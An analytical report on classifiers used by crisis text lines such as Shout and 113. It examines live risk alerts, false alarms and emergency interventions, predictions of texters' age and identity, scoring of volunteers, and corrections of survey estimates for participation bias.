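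Live scoring also creates more chances for error, because the software calculates a new score after every message. Texters at SafeUT send about 25 messages per conversation. If each new score had a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation would be 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. Real scores change gradually, so the true figure would be lower but still above 1%, which is why a service has to count false alarms per conversation rather than per score.

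When the software misses a texter at risk during a conversation, it does harm mainly by falsely reassuring the volunteer. If Tom gets no alert, he may conclude that Leah is safe and skip a question he would otherwise have asked. Displaying "low risk" on his screen would make this more likely, so the software should show only alerts. Even then, volunteers may come to assume that a texter is safe when no alert appears.

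### What an emergency intervention can do

The most serious consequence of a false alarm is an emergency intervention that the texter didn't need. Mental Health Innovations counts 27,810 emergency interventions in Shout's first two million conversations. That is 1.4% of conversations, which would be about 28 interventions a day at the current volume. The conversations involved 675,000 people, so at most 4.1% of texters had an intervention. The total doesn't separate interventions that texters agreed to from those they didn't. About 1% of callers to 988 receive an involuntary intervention, according to data from its administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health, reported by CBS News.

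At Shout, the safeguarding team, not an alert, decides whether to send an ambulance, and it tries to tell the texter first. But alerts change which conversations the team examines and its frame of mind when it does so. If clinicians wrongly referred 1 in 100 of those 140 daily false alarms, Shout would carry out about 500 extra interventions a year.

Most of the published evidence on harm is American. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research linking police involvement to arrests, injuries and shootings. The risk of a shooting is much lower in the UK, where most police officers don't carry guns, but officers arriving can still frighten a texter or reveal to a violent parent that their child asked for help.

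People who have used hotlines describe other losses. In a small survey covered by Mad in America, 20 of 43 respondents named police intervention or violence as a risk of calling. Respondents also mentioned losing a job, expulsion from school and unwanted contact with abusive relatives. Several had experienced an intervention without consent, and all found it unhelpful. The survey gives examples of what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) also draws on accounts from people who have sought help, and focuses on coercion.

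Interventions also damage trust among people who never experience one. According to CBS News, a Pew survey found that around one in five US adults worry that using 988 could bring the police or force them into hospital. Someone with that fear may not contact a text line, or may text without mentioning a suicide plan. If texters learn that software is searching their messages for signs of danger, more of them may hold back, which would leave less information for both the volunteer and the classifier.

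The case for intervening is strongest when a person has begun a suicide attempt or is about to. In a 2022 statement on why 988 sometimes involves the police, Vibrant argues that a service whose main purpose is to prevent suicide must act to protect such people. Crisis Text Line gives the example of a texter whose first message described an attempt in progress. The software moved the message to the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the texter within an hour. The texter could have died if the service had waited for consent, but this is a single success chosen by the service, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

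988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous and disproportionately harms some communities, and that a police response is of "questionable efficacy" in preventing suicide. It still defends acting without consent when somebody is unable or unwilling to give it, but recommends safety plans, relatives or mobile crisis teams where possible. Vera Institute of Justice's *Learning from Grassroots Responses* goes further, urging services to minimise interventions without consent and send civilian responders instead of police. It describes one US line, Call BlackLine, whose policy is never to call the police.

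Intervening without a texter's consent seems justified when a clinician has read the conversation, believes the texter's life is in immediate danger and can't agree on a safety plan with them. A risk score should be used only to bring the conversation to the clinician's attention. It shouldn't count as evidence that any of these conditions is met, because it is calculated from messages the clinician can read.

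### Do alerts help, and do staff lean on them?

Published accounts of these systems report accuracy and waiting times, which don't show whether texters came to less harm. Faster answers for people in danger are probably good in themselves. Alerts during a conversation need stronger evidence, because they work only by changing what staff do and can change it for the worse.

Suppose volunteers ask about suicide in 90% of conversations where there is real risk. The service then introduces alerts with SafeUT's sensitivity, which means the software flags 62% of these conversations, and volunteers ask in 98% of the flagged ones. If they still ask in 90% of the unflagged ones, the overall rate rises to 95%. But if the lack of an alert reassures them and they ask in only 77% of the unflagged ones, the overall rate falls back to 90%, and if they ask in less than 77%, the service is less safe than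 it was without the software.

Supervisors may have the opposite problem. If six out of seven emergency alerts are false, a supervisor who has just dismissed six may barely look at the next one.

Neville interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line and found that some consult ChatGPT when they feel unsure, even though the platform has its own approved resources. One described taking a couple of points from its answer, adding an idea of their own and sending the result to the texter. Another pasted parts of real conversations into it. The interviews don't show how common this is or how volunteers would treat a risk score, but they suggest that a service can't assume volunteers will use a score only as intended.

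A trial could settle much of this. The service would randomly assign half its volunteers to receive alerts. It would randomise volunteers rather than individual conversations because someone who gets an alert in one conversation may ask more questions in the next. Experts who don't know which group a volunteer is in would judge whether the volunteer had assessed the risk properly. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of at-risk conversations assessed properly would take about 200 such conversations per group, or somewhat more, because each volunteer handles several. Detecting a fall in later suicide attempts from 2% to 1.5% would take nearly 11,000 texters per group, and the service would have to follow up people who contacted it anonymously. The smaller trial is realistic for a service of Shout's size and should come first.

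### Introducing live alerts in stages

A service should begin with a silent run, as the previous section recommended. At Shout's current volume, a month would include about 840 emergency interventions, enough to measure sensitivity to within about three percentage points. The most important figure would be the time between the model's first alert and when the volunteer or supervisor noticed the danger. If alerts usually come after someone has already noticed, they aren't worth the interruption. A clinician should read the highest-scoring conversations the same day, because it would be wrong to record possible danger and leave it unread for a month.

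Next, the service should compare the model's scores with its supervisors' judgments. Software can cut off a sample of past conversations at fixed points, such as after 10 and 20 messages, and supervisors who haven't seen the scores can say whether they would step in. The sample must include conversations the model didn't flag.

Shout could use its conversation simulator to test how volunteers respond to alerts without involving real texters. The simulator, which more than 7,100 trainees have used, can simulate a texter with suicidal thoughts. Including some false alerts and omitting some correct ones would show whether volunteers still ask the right questions when the software is wrong.

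Limited live use should start with supervisors, who are trained to dismiss false alarms and have the authority to act when an alert is correct. Each alert should link to the messages that set it off, and the supervisor should record whether it was useful. If volunteers get prompts later, choosing at random which volunteers get them would let the rollout serve as the trial described above.

After launch, the service needs to keep checking a random sample of unflagged conversations for missed danger. It should also track waiting times, dismissed alerts and emergency interventions, broken down by group where it has the data. It should keep calculating the score for a small random share of conversations but hide it from staff. Otherwise the alerts will influence the labels, and a model retrained on those labels may seem to improve when staff are only agreeing with it more often. Mental Health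 Innovations says it never deploys AI models without ongoing monitoring.

The service should set a rule for switching the alerts off before launch, when nobody is under pressure to defend the project. The rule could apply if false alarms exceed an agreed number two weeks in a row, if volunteers begin asking about suicide less often, or if interventions rise and clinicians reviewing them find that more were unnecessary. The clinical lead should be able to switch the alerts off immediately without the data team's approval. Volunteers should work some shifts without alerts so that they can manage when that happens.

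A clinician should make every decision about an emergency intervention, as the law may already require. The clinician should read the conversation first and record reasons that would make sense to someone who had never seen the score. The service shouldn't pass the score to the police or ambulance crew, who could mistake it for a diagnosis.

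## Predicting age, identity and whether the conversation helped

Leah never answered the texter survey, so Shout doesn't know how old she is or whether Tom helped her. Cahn's model predicts both, along with her gender, race and sexual orientation. It predicts age well, but for some of the other questions, guessing the same answer for every texter would be right about as often, or more often.

### Accuracy compared with a constant guess

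The table sets the model's accuracy beside the score from always guessing the commonest answer.

| Survey answer | Model's accuracy | Constant guess, from survey shares | Constant guess, from estimated test shares | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 21 or under | 88.4% | – | 59% | 0.76 |
| Found the conversation helpful | 90.0% | 85% | 88% | 0.53 |
| Male | 86.3% | 84% | 87% | 0.38 |
| Heterosexual | 61.0% | 66% | 57% | 0.20 |
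| White | 85.9% | 89% | 91% | 0.17 |

There are two columns for the constant guess because Cahn doesn't give the share of each answer in the test data, which may differ from the share in the whole survey. We can estimate the test shares from the published F1 and MCC. If the model predicts each answer as often as it occurs, then:

share = (F1 − MCC) ÷ (1 − MCC)

For White texters this gives (0.922 − 0.172) ÷ (1 − 0.172), or about 91%. The estimated shares reproduce all five published accuracies, so they are probably close. The gap is largest for sexual orientation, possibly because a frequent texter counts once in the survey results but many times in the test data.

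By this estimate, 1,000 test conversations include about 906 with White texters and 94 with others. The model labels 94 texters as not White, but 71 of them are White. It also misses 71 of the 94 texters who are not White, identifying only 23, so it makes 142 mistakes in total. Labelling everybody White would make only 94 mistakes, but it would identify none of the people a charity might be trying to reach.

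Accuracy understates how useful the model is for predicting helpfulness. The model is 90.0% accurate, only about two points better than labeling every conversation helpful. But about 59% of the conversations it labels unhelpful really are unhelpful (72 of 122 in every 1,000 conversations), compared with 12% of conversations picked at random from the same set. A coach looking for unhelpful conversations would therefore search about five times as efficiently with the model.

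Gender falls in between. Of 128 texters whom the model labels male, about 59 are male. Cahn cites a review of social media studies in which models predicted gender with an average accuracy of 83%, often using names and profile pictures. Another model, which had only the text of tweets from equal numbers of men and women, was 55.6% accurate. Shout's model would be about 69% accurate on an evenly split set.

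The words in a conversation add little to predictions of race. A simple model that used only the length and speed of the conversation had an MCC of 0.158, almost as high as the large model's 0.172. Making the network bigger didn't improve predictions of race or sexual orientation. Cahn concludes that many conversations don't contain the answer. A current language model might pick up more hints, but it can't reliably infer something that a texter's messages don't reflect.

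### How a conversation gives away a texter's age

Some texters state their age, often because a volunteer has asked, but word choice and spelling also give clues. Liu and colleagues found that school words such as "lesson" and "bullying", and words for friends and parents, were cues that a texter was 13 or under. In Cahn's data, texters under 18 were more likely to use abbreviations such as "idk", "tho" and "rlly".

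A score near 0 or 1 means the model is more confident. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 98.2% when Cahn kept only the quarter of conversations with the highest scores and the quarter with the lowest. It was 100% on the most confident fifth. These conversations probably have the plainest evidence, such as a texter who gives her age and worries about a maths lesson. They probably also include few texters close to the dividing age, since it is easier to tell a 15-year-old from a 50-year-old than a 20-year-old from a 23-year-old.

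The model's accuracy is 88.4% overall and 98.2% on the half of conversations where it is most confident, so it must be 78.6% on the other half, which contains about 92% of the mistakes. A service that acts only on confident predictions would get reliable answers for half its texters and would have to ask the others directly.

Even the 98.2% figure may overstate how well the model would do in everyday use. It covers only texters who answered the survey, and those who don't may write differently. Cahn also copied each texter's age to their other conversations, so the model may have matched a few texters to their conversations in the training data instead of inferring their age.

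For safeguarding, 21 is also the wrong dividing line, because a 19-year-old whom the model correctly labels "21 or under" is an adult. A service that wants to find children needs to test predictions for under-18s separately, and Cahn gives no accuracy figure for that group. In a live conversation, a texter may not mention their age until near the end, and until then the model would have to rely on style and subject matter.

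### When the model gets a texter wrong

A good prediction of age could help a volunteer suggest suitable resources, as Cahn proposes, or help a supervisor find conversations in which a child described abuse and the volunteer didn't realise the texter was a child. But with the published accuracy and the same mix of texters, the model would wrongly label about 58 in every 1,000 conversations as coming from somebody aged 21 or under, and a similar number as coming from somebody older. Piwek counts 1.2 million Shout conversations over two years, or roughly 1,640 a day, so the model would make about 95 mistakes of each kind a day.

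Nobody seems to have measured the harm that mistaking an adult for a child could do. Adults whose lives involve children may be most at risk, because a mother who texts about her son's bullying, or a teacher who dreads his lessons, uses many of the same words as a pupil. The volunteer might then suggest talking to a parent or teacher, which would make the texter think nobody was listening. If the service began child protection procedures, it could also reveal to others that the adult had asked for help.

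Mistaking a child for an adult is usually worse than the reverse. A 14-year-old who cares for her sick mother may write about rent and medicines in full sentences. If the volunteer thinks she is 30, he may send her to an adult service that will turn her away, or treat the end of a relationship with an older man as an ordinary break-up.

When the model predicts that a texter is a child, the volunteer should therefore ask their age, which adds only one message if the model is wrong. The service shouldn't silently replace the texter's answer with the model's prediction. It can't rely completely on the answer either, because young texters may hide their age if they worry about how people will see them. When a confident prediction contradicts what the texter said, a supervisor should read the conversation.

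Predictions about identity depend on looser associations. Liu and colleagues found that "adhd" and "dysphoria" were among the words that influenced their autism classifier, and that "autism" was a cue to non-binary gender. These conditions and identities occur together more often than chance would predict, but a texter with ADHD may not be autistic, and a man may write messages that resemble those of most women. A model is most likely to mislabel people who don't fit the pattern for their group, so support designed around its labels would suit them least.

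The labels can distort research too. Cahn hoped that predicted survey answers would show which topics different groups discuss. Suppose 40% of men and 20% of other texters mention problems at work. More than half of the texters the model labels male are not male, so work would come up in about 29% of the conversations labeled male and 22% of the rest. The 20-point gap would look much smaller than it is. If the model treated mentions of work as a sign that a texter is male, the gap could instead look larger than it is, because the model would be selecting men who talk about work. Researchers who want to compare groups should use the answers texters gave themselves, even though fewer are available.

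### Three measures of a successful conversation

Shout also wants to know how well its volunteers are doing. Coaches told Cahn about common mistakes, such as not using the texter's name, offering solutions before exploring the problem, or asking so many short questions that the conversation feels like an interrogation. Labelling enough conversations for these mistakes would take experts a lot of time. A checklist wouldn't work either, because a conversation can include a sympathetic sentence and still be poor. Cahn instead trained the model to predict three things that might correlate with a volunteer's skill.

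| Prediction from one conversation | Source of the label | Conversations with a label | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| How this texter rated it | Texter survey | 30,085 | 22% |
| How texters usually rate this volunteer | Survey answers from earlier conversations | 134,509 | 25% |
| How experienced the volunteer is | Number of conversations so far | 233,882 | 52% |

A model that explains 100% of the variance predicts every label exactly, while one that explains 0% does no better than always predicting the average. The 22% understates how well the model ranks conversations by rating. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.562 with the real ratings, so after simple rescaling they could explain 0.562², or 32%, of the variance. The model is better at separating poor conversations from good ones than good from excellent. Its MCC falls from 0.51 for predicting a rating above 1 to 0.39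 for predicting a rating above 4.

The volunteer's usual rating is meant to reduce the influence of any one texter. For each conversation, Cahn took texters' earlier survey answers about the volunteer, calculated the share that said the conversation was helpful, and converted that share to a rank. Volunteers needed only five answers to get a label, which is very few. A volunteer whom 85% of texters find helpful has a 44% chance of getting five positive answers out of five and a 16% chance of getting three or fewer, so luck could place the same volunteer near the top or the bottom.

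The label for experience is a rank based on how many conversations the volunteer has had. Shout already uses this number to decide which volunteers may do more, such as handle two conversations at once.

### Skill, or the texter's problem and mood

A texter's rating partly reflects things the volunteer can't control. In Piwek's analysis of Shout's feedback from 2024 and 2025, 15% of the comments from texters who had rated their conversation unhelpful were positive or partly positive. Some of these texters thanked the volunteer for trying but said they needed another kind of support. Another 6% of the comments were complaints about long waits or slow replies, and only 2% were complaints that the volunteer was dismissive or condescending.

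About 12% of the negative comments concerned time limits or conversations that closed while the texter was away from the phone. Shout sets the time limit, but found that volunteers often mentioned it only just before closing, and that some used a list of resources to get out of a difficult conversation. It now encourages volunteers to explain the limit at the start. A rating can therefore reflect Shout's rule, how the volunteer handled it, or both.

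The model can use the text to predict a rating in many ways without measuring the volunteer's skill. Texters who found their conversation helpful wrote about 82 more words on average than those who didn't, and the gap between messages was about 16 seconds shorter. A good volunteer may have encouraged them to write more, or they may have been more willing to talk from the start. Warm thanks at the end of a conversation are also a strong clue to the rating, whatever the reason for the gratitude.

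Averaging a volunteer's ratings removes some of this noise but doesn't correct for differences in the people they talk to. Some volunteers work mainly at night, and senior ones get more of the severe cases. If texters give lower ratings at night, a volunteer who works only at night will look worse however many conversations the service collects, because more data only reduces random error. Cahn thinks the effect is unlikely to be large because the dataset is big and has many volunteers, but that reasoning doesn't account for this bias.

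The model may also recognise individual volunteers. Many have favourite greetings and phrases, and a model trained on a volunteer's conversations could learn that a particular greeting goes with high ratings. To rule this out, researchers should keep all of a volunteer's conversations in the same part of the data split, and do the same for each texter. A model predicting a volunteer's experience could also rely on clues to the date. No volunteer could have much experience when the service opened in February 2018, so an old automated message or a mention of Covid helps the model estimate how much experience the volunteer is likely to have.

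Even a perfect estimate of a counsellor's experience wouldn't measure their skill. Two coaches told Cahn that new volunteers may follow the recommended structure closely, while those with more experience develop their own style, "for better or worse". Researchers are starting to study this change directly. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) compares counsellors' early and late replies at similar low points in a conversation. In one example, the later replies contain more direct statements of care and more attempts to clarify the person's situation.

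Cahn argues that perfect accuracy would be undesirable, because the predictions of a model that ignores individual texters' quirks should sometimes differ from their ratings. That is reasonable, but the predictions would also differ if the model failed to detect the volunteer's skill, and the accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Cahn planned to have coaches read the conversations each measure ranked best and worst and say how useful the selections were. The abstract of the journal version, *Novel application of deep learning to evaluate conversations*, still lists "robust outcome metrics" as an aim but gives no result from the coaches.

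Two simpler tests would help. Shout could predict the rating from only the messages the texter sent before the volunteer's first reply. Any part of the rating that these messages predict can't be due to the volunteer. Shout could also compare volunteers on duty in the same hour. Because the queue gives texters to whoever is free, these volunteers would get a similar mix of problems, as long as Shout counts each conversation under the person who first answered it, even if a supervisor took over. Cahn suggests a more technical fix, adversarial training, which penalises the model for using features that predict the topic, time of day or texter's characteristics.

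Other services use different definitions of success, and none avoids the problem entirely.

- In *SAGE* (2026), volunteers at a crisis chat service rate the relief they think they provided from 1 to 5, so they are marking their own work.
- *Towards Understanding Counseling Conversations* (2024) uses the answers of people who contacted a US child abuse hotline and said whether they felt more positive afterwards.
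- In *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), a Crisis Text Line conversation counts as a failure if the texter stops replying, although some may have fallen asleep. The researchers paired 500 such conversations with 500 successful ones of similar length, so a model can't succeed just by measuring length.
- *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service* follows people's own words from the beginning to the end of 6,618 chats. This needs no survey, but it leaves out the two thirds of contacts with fewer than ten messages from the person seeking help.

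### What 113 learned from its chats

The Dutch service 113 asks people about their state of mind before and after a chat, which measures change better than a single rating. *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) used answers from 6,903 people who contacted 113 between August 2021 and January 2023. The questionnaire has nine items, including hopelessness, feeling trapped and the desire to live. A chat counted as "improved" if the total score was better afterwards by any amount, and otherwise as "not improved".

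Most chats ended in improvement, so the researchers randomly removed some of these until the two groups were the same size. They used 6,000 chats to build the models and 903 newer ones to test them. The best model turned each message into a list of numbers and learned how much weight to give it. It classified 68.3% of the test chats correctly. The published precision and sensitivity imply that the test chats were also evenly split, so guessing would score about 50%.

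A word-count model reached 63.8%. BERT models, which could process only part of a chat, reached 57.0% when given the beginning and 62.9% when given the end. This fits the idea that how the person feels is clearer at the end, but it also means that the model gets much of its information after most of the counselling is over.

Salmi and colleagues then looked for the counsellor messages that most influenced the model. They kept only chats that the model had classified correctly and confidently. They identified the influential messages both from the model's weights and by removing one message at a time to see how the prediction changed. Two psychologists from the helpline described what the counsellor was doing in each message.

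In chats that improved, influential messages often praised or encouraged the person, or offered practical steps suited to their situation. In chats that didn't improve, the most common pattern was an early ending, often because the counsellor sent the person to a GP, another helpline or the emergency services. In others, the counsellor apologised for slow replies because the line was busy, or connected poorly with the person, for example by pasting in a standard list of suggestions.

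Only the last of these is clearly about skill. One influential message told the person that the chat was only for people with suicidal thoughts, which is a rule of the service. Another may come from a counsellor handling several chats because too few colleagues are on duty. Even the encouraging messages may result from improvement rather than cause it. Salmi and colleagues noticed that counsellors in successful chats often thanked people for a compliment, and those thanks are very unlikely to have made people feel better.

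The finding about standard messages is more convincing because Shout found the same thing with a different method. But counsellors may paste in text when they are overworked or can't get through to a texter. To find out whether personal replies help, a service could train a random selection of volunteers to write them, then compare texters' ratings of those volunteers with their ratings of the others.

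Later work at 113 has moved towards judging what counsellors do. *Automated behavioral coding to enhance the effectiveness of motivational interviewing* (Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that labels messages according to motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for change. The researchers used 253 chats with about 24,000 messages, according to VU Amsterdam's *Mathematics research supports counselors at 113 suicide prevention*. The model chose the correct label from 17 options for a counsellor's message 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69.

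The same model was 90% accurate at predicting whether a counsellor's message drew out talk of change, but the kappa was slightly lower, at 0.66. The two kappas imply that chance alone would give about 71% agreement on this yes/no question and only about 10% on the 17 labels, so the 72% on the labels is the better result. A label such as "open question" is also fairer than a predicted rating, because a coach can check it against the message and it depends less on how the person felt.

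Salmi also developed an assistant that searches successful past chats and suggests text to a counsellor during a difficult one. Amsterdam Science Park (2024) describes a randomised study in which 27 counsellors had the assistant and 21 didn't. According to CWI's *AI tool can help improve quality of 113 counselling*, counsellors reported little difference in confidence in their own ability and used the assistant mainly when they didn't know how to reach somebody. With 48 counsellors, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, and counsellors' confidence doesn't show whether the assistant helped the people they chatted with. The suggestions could also make replies sound less personal, a problem identified using the earlier model.

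### Scoring volunteers

Shout already uses its tool for spotting robotic conversations to help decide which volunteers get extra attention. The tool measures something much narrower than overall skill, and a coach can check whether a flagged conversation was robotic.

Even this narrow label can change when volunteers write the same way as before. Complaints about robotic conversations jumped shortly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and have been increasing since. Mental Health Innovations suggests that texters may now be more likely to suspect they are talking to a machine. If the service retrained its model on newer complaints, the model might flag a volunteer for messages that nobody objected to in 2021.

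Volunteers should also have a say in how Shout uses a model that estimates their ability. Cahn's discussion of ethics covers texters' privacy at length but doesn't mention whether volunteers agreed to the model. They know that coaches read some of their conversations, and they can reasonably expect feedback. A score for every conversation is different because Shout can store it, compare volunteers and use it to decide who progresses. Shout should tell volunteers what it calculates and let them see their scores. If it wants to use the scores for more than choosing conversations to review, it should ask them first, and those who refuse should still be able to volunteer.

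Comparing volunteers fairly would take far more survey ratings than most of them ever receive. If texters find 85% of conversations helpful across the service but only 75% of one volunteer's, the service would need about 110 survey answers about that volunteer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two conversations a week, with one in ten texters answering the survey, collecting them would take more than ten years. A model can predict a rating for every conversation immediately, but its predictions will contain errors and may be unfair to volunteers who work at night or write in an unusual style.

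If 1,000 equally skilled volunteers each get a noisy score and the service coaches the lowest 5%, it will coach 50 people who are no worse than the others. Most of them will score higher the next month because their low scores were due to chance, so the coaching will seem to have worked even if it had no effect. To test whether coaching helps, the service can coach a randomly chosen half of the low scorers and compare them with the other half.

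Volunteers who know about the score may start writing to raise it. There is no direct evidence of this at Shout, but they could prolong a conversation, prompt the texter for thanks at the end or copy the phrases of experienced colleagues. The most dangerous possibility is that a volunteer hesitates to send someone to the emergency services because they expect a lower score. In 113's results, sending someone there often went with a "not improved" chat. Hiding how the score works would make it harder to manipulate but also harder for volunteers to challenge.

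It is safest to use the score only to select some conversations for a coach to read. The coach should get a mix of flagged and randomly chosen conversations, without knowing which is which, and give feedback on particular messages. If the coach finds no more problems in the flagged conversations than in the random ones, the service should stop using the score.

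## Estimating all texters from the few who answered

Cahn also used the model to estimate how all of Shout's texters would have answered the survey. Among texters who answered whether their conversation was helpful, 85% said it was. Cahn estimates that about 46% would have said so if every texter had answered.

A drop that large would change what Shout can claim about its service. But the estimate depends on an assumption that probably fails for texters who leave partway through a conversation, so the true figure could be well above or below 46%.

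Shout can't reuse another survey's correction, because participation bias can run in either direction. Cahn cites an opt-in survey that put women at 39.9% of Wikipedia's American readers, but a slightly later study with better sampling found an even split. At Shout, by contrast, women seem more likely than others to answer.

### How the correction works

Cahn treats the model as if it knew the right answer in a fraction *m* of conversations and guessed in the rest. The guesses follow the training data, so if 85% of the training conversations were helpful, the model guesses "helpful" 85% of the time. For a new group of texters, this gives:

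predicted share = *m* × true share + (1 − *m*) × training share

A perfect model (*m* = 1) predicts the true share, and a useless one (*m* = 0) repeats the training share. Any model in between gives a figure that is too close to the survey result, so simply counting its predictions understates the participation bias. Solving for the true share removes this pull:

true share = (predicted share − (1 − *m*) × training share) ÷ *m*

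This is a version of the standard correction for an imperfect medical test, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive it as:

true share = (predicted share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The two formulas match. If a texter found the conversation helpful, Cahn's imaginary model labels it correctly when it has the right answer or guesses "helpful", so sensitivity is *m* + (1 − *m*) × training share. If the texter didn't find it helpful, the model is wrong only when it guesses "helpful", so specificity is 1 − (1 − *m*) × training share. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is therefore *m*, and substituting these values turns the second formula into the first.

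Cahn takes *m* from the model's MCC on conversations with survey answers. In general, the MCC is

(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × √(true share × (1 − true share) ÷ (predicted share × (1 − predicted share)))

Cahn set the model's threshold so that it predicted "helpful" as often as texters in the training data had said so. The square root is then 1, and the MCC equals *m*. Cahn supported this link with simulations, but it follows exactly from the algebra whenever the two shares match.

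### From 85% to 46%

The MCC for helpfulness is 0.531. Cahn doesn't report what share of conversations the model labelled helpful before the correction, but we can work backwards from the result:

0.531 × 46% + 0.469 × 85% ≈ 64%

So the model's own predictions account for the fall from 85% to 64%, and the correction accounts for the rest. (If Cahn's 46% already includes respondents' own answers, the model's share for everyone else would be 61% or 62%.)

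The correction assumes that *m* is the same for texters who skipped the survey as for those who answered, but nobody has measured it for those who skipped. The table shows our calculation of what the 64% would mean for other values of *m*.

| *m* among texters who didn't answer | Estimated share who found it helpful |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.53 (Cahn's value) | 46% |
| 0.7 | 55% |
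| 1 | 64% |

Cahn's published 99% confidence interval, 45.45% to 46.51%, is far narrower than this because it covers only the random variation in a large number of predictions. The analysis kept about 186,000 conversations, and random variation in that many gives a margin of about 0.5 percentage points either way, almost exactly the margin in the published interval.

The interval should at least include the uncertainty in measuring *m*. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which estimates how often police crash reports mention pregnancy, makes this point about any correction that uses estimated sensitivity and specificity. If Cahn's test data contained 3,000 rated conversations, 450 of them unhelpful, the margin would grow from half a point to about six points either way, giving a range of roughly 40% to 52%. This range still assumes that the model makes the same kinds of mistakes on both groups.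 Cahn acknowledges that the intervals leave out errors in the mathematical model, and that the MCC may differ when the training data are very unrepresentative.

### Do texters who skip the survey write the same way?

The correction works only if people with the same opinion of their conversation write alike, whether or not they answer the survey. Statisticians call a measurement with this property a shadow variable. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2015) defines it as a variable that is related to the missing answer but, among people with the same true answer, is unrelated to whether they gave it.

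In an example from *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (2021), researchers want teachers' assessments of children, but some teachers don't reply. A parent's report is likely to agree with the teacher's view and unlikely to affect whether the teacher replies, so the researchers can use it in place of the missing assessment.

Cahn's prediction is less suitable than a parent's report because it comes from the same conversation that affects whether the texter answers. Suppose Leah found Tom helpful but fell asleep before saying goodbye. She never thanked him, so the model is more likely to label the conversation unhelpful. She is also less likely to open the survey link. Falling asleep makes both a wrong prediction and a missing answer more likely, which the assumption rules out.

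This could account for almost the whole result. Cahn's figures imply a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 60%. If sensitivity were only 70% among texters who skipped the survey, because many satisfied ones left without a goodbye, the model's estimate of 64% would correspond to a true share of 81%. The true share could also be lower than the estimate. If dissatisfied texters who skip the survey tend to be polite, and specificity among them fell to 45%, it would be about 24%.

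Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, study nearly the same problem, where some customers leave no rating but the company has kept their full chats. Under the assumption, texters with the same true opinion have the same odds of skipping the survey, whatever the model predicted for them. The paper points out that the observed data can't directly test this, and it offers a way to see how much depends on it. The researcher divides texters who share a true opinion into two groups by the model's prediction, lets each group's odds of skipping differ from the average by some factor, and recalculates the range of possible answers.

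For Shout, we calculate that a factor of 1.5 widens the estimate to between 13% and 60%. This is a small departure, because if 10% of texters with a given opinion answer on average, it allows response rates between about 7% and 14%. For non-respondents to be as satisfied as respondents, the factor would have to be about 3.7, which allows response rates from 3% to 29%. Such a big difference is conceivable between people who fell asleep and people who said a warm goodbye.

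The survey probably overstates how many texters were helped, but by how much is unknown. Shout could narrow the range by applying the correction separately to conversations that ended with a goodbye and those that stopped without one. Some texters in the second group answered the survey, so Shout can measure how well the model works on them.

Cahn tested the correction on images of handwritten digits. He trained a model to recognise fives on a set in which 24.8% of the images were fives, then used it to estimate their share in a test set where it was 8.9%. The results matched the formula closely. But Cahn had created the difference by removing images from the training set, and the remaining fives looked much like any others, so the test only shows that the algebra works when the assumption holds. A harder test would be to train the model only on texters who answered the survey within minutes,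 then estimate the share who gave a particular answer among those who responded a day later, since Shout has their answers too.

In Cahn's analysis, "everybody" also excludes the 30% of conversations that were very short. If 46% of the texters in the remaining conversations were helped, the share for all conversations could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the excluded texters were helped, to 63%, if all of them were.

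### Age, gender and other groups

Cahn applied the same correction to the questions about texters themselves.

| Share of conversations with texters who are | Survey | Corrected, 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 33.9% | 28.9% to 29.5% |
| Female | 80.3% | 73.6% to 74.8% |
| White | 89.4% | 80.7% to 83.1% |
| Asian | 3.9% | 4.6% to 6.4% |
| Living with ADD or ADHD | 7.1% | 2.4% to 4.5% |

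The estimate for under-18s is the most reliable. It combines the ages respondents gave with a corrected estimate of 27.2% to 28.0% for everyone else. The published figures imply that age was known for about a quarter of conversations. The model also predicts age well. If *m* for this question is about 0.76, as it is for being 21 or under, the correction changes the estimate for non-respondents by only one or two points. If *m* were anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, that estimate would still be between 26% and 29%.

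Race is at the other extreme, with an *m* of only 0.17. Working backwards, the model must have labelled about 88% of conversations as coming from White texters, one or two points below the survey figure. Dividing by 0.17 multiplies that small gap by nearly six. It would do the same to a gap unrelated to race, such as one caused by non-respondents writing about different problems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is only slightly above 1. The corrected figures for race are too sensitive to small errors to guide decisions, despite their narrow intervals.

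The estimate for women falls between these two. The model's MCC for recognising men is 0.38, so the correction multiplies any gap by about 2.6.

These figures are all shares of conversations, so a woman who has 50 conversations counts 50 times. Shout can't use them to work out how many different women it has supported.

### One in 16 texters, or one in 80?

Liu and colleagues made no such correction in their estimates for autism, non-binary gender and age. They simply counted the model's predictions.

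| | Survey | Predicted for all conversations | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism diagnosis | 6.18% | 1.28% | 95.3% |
| Non-binary gender | 4.94% | 1.60% | 95.9% |
| Aged 13 or under | 6.63% | 4.35% | 95.8% |

They conclude that the survey over-represents autistic and non-binary texters by a factor of five. Their figures put the factor at nearly five for autistic texters but only about three for non-binary texters. More importantly, either gap could come from the model failing to identify some of the texters in these groups.

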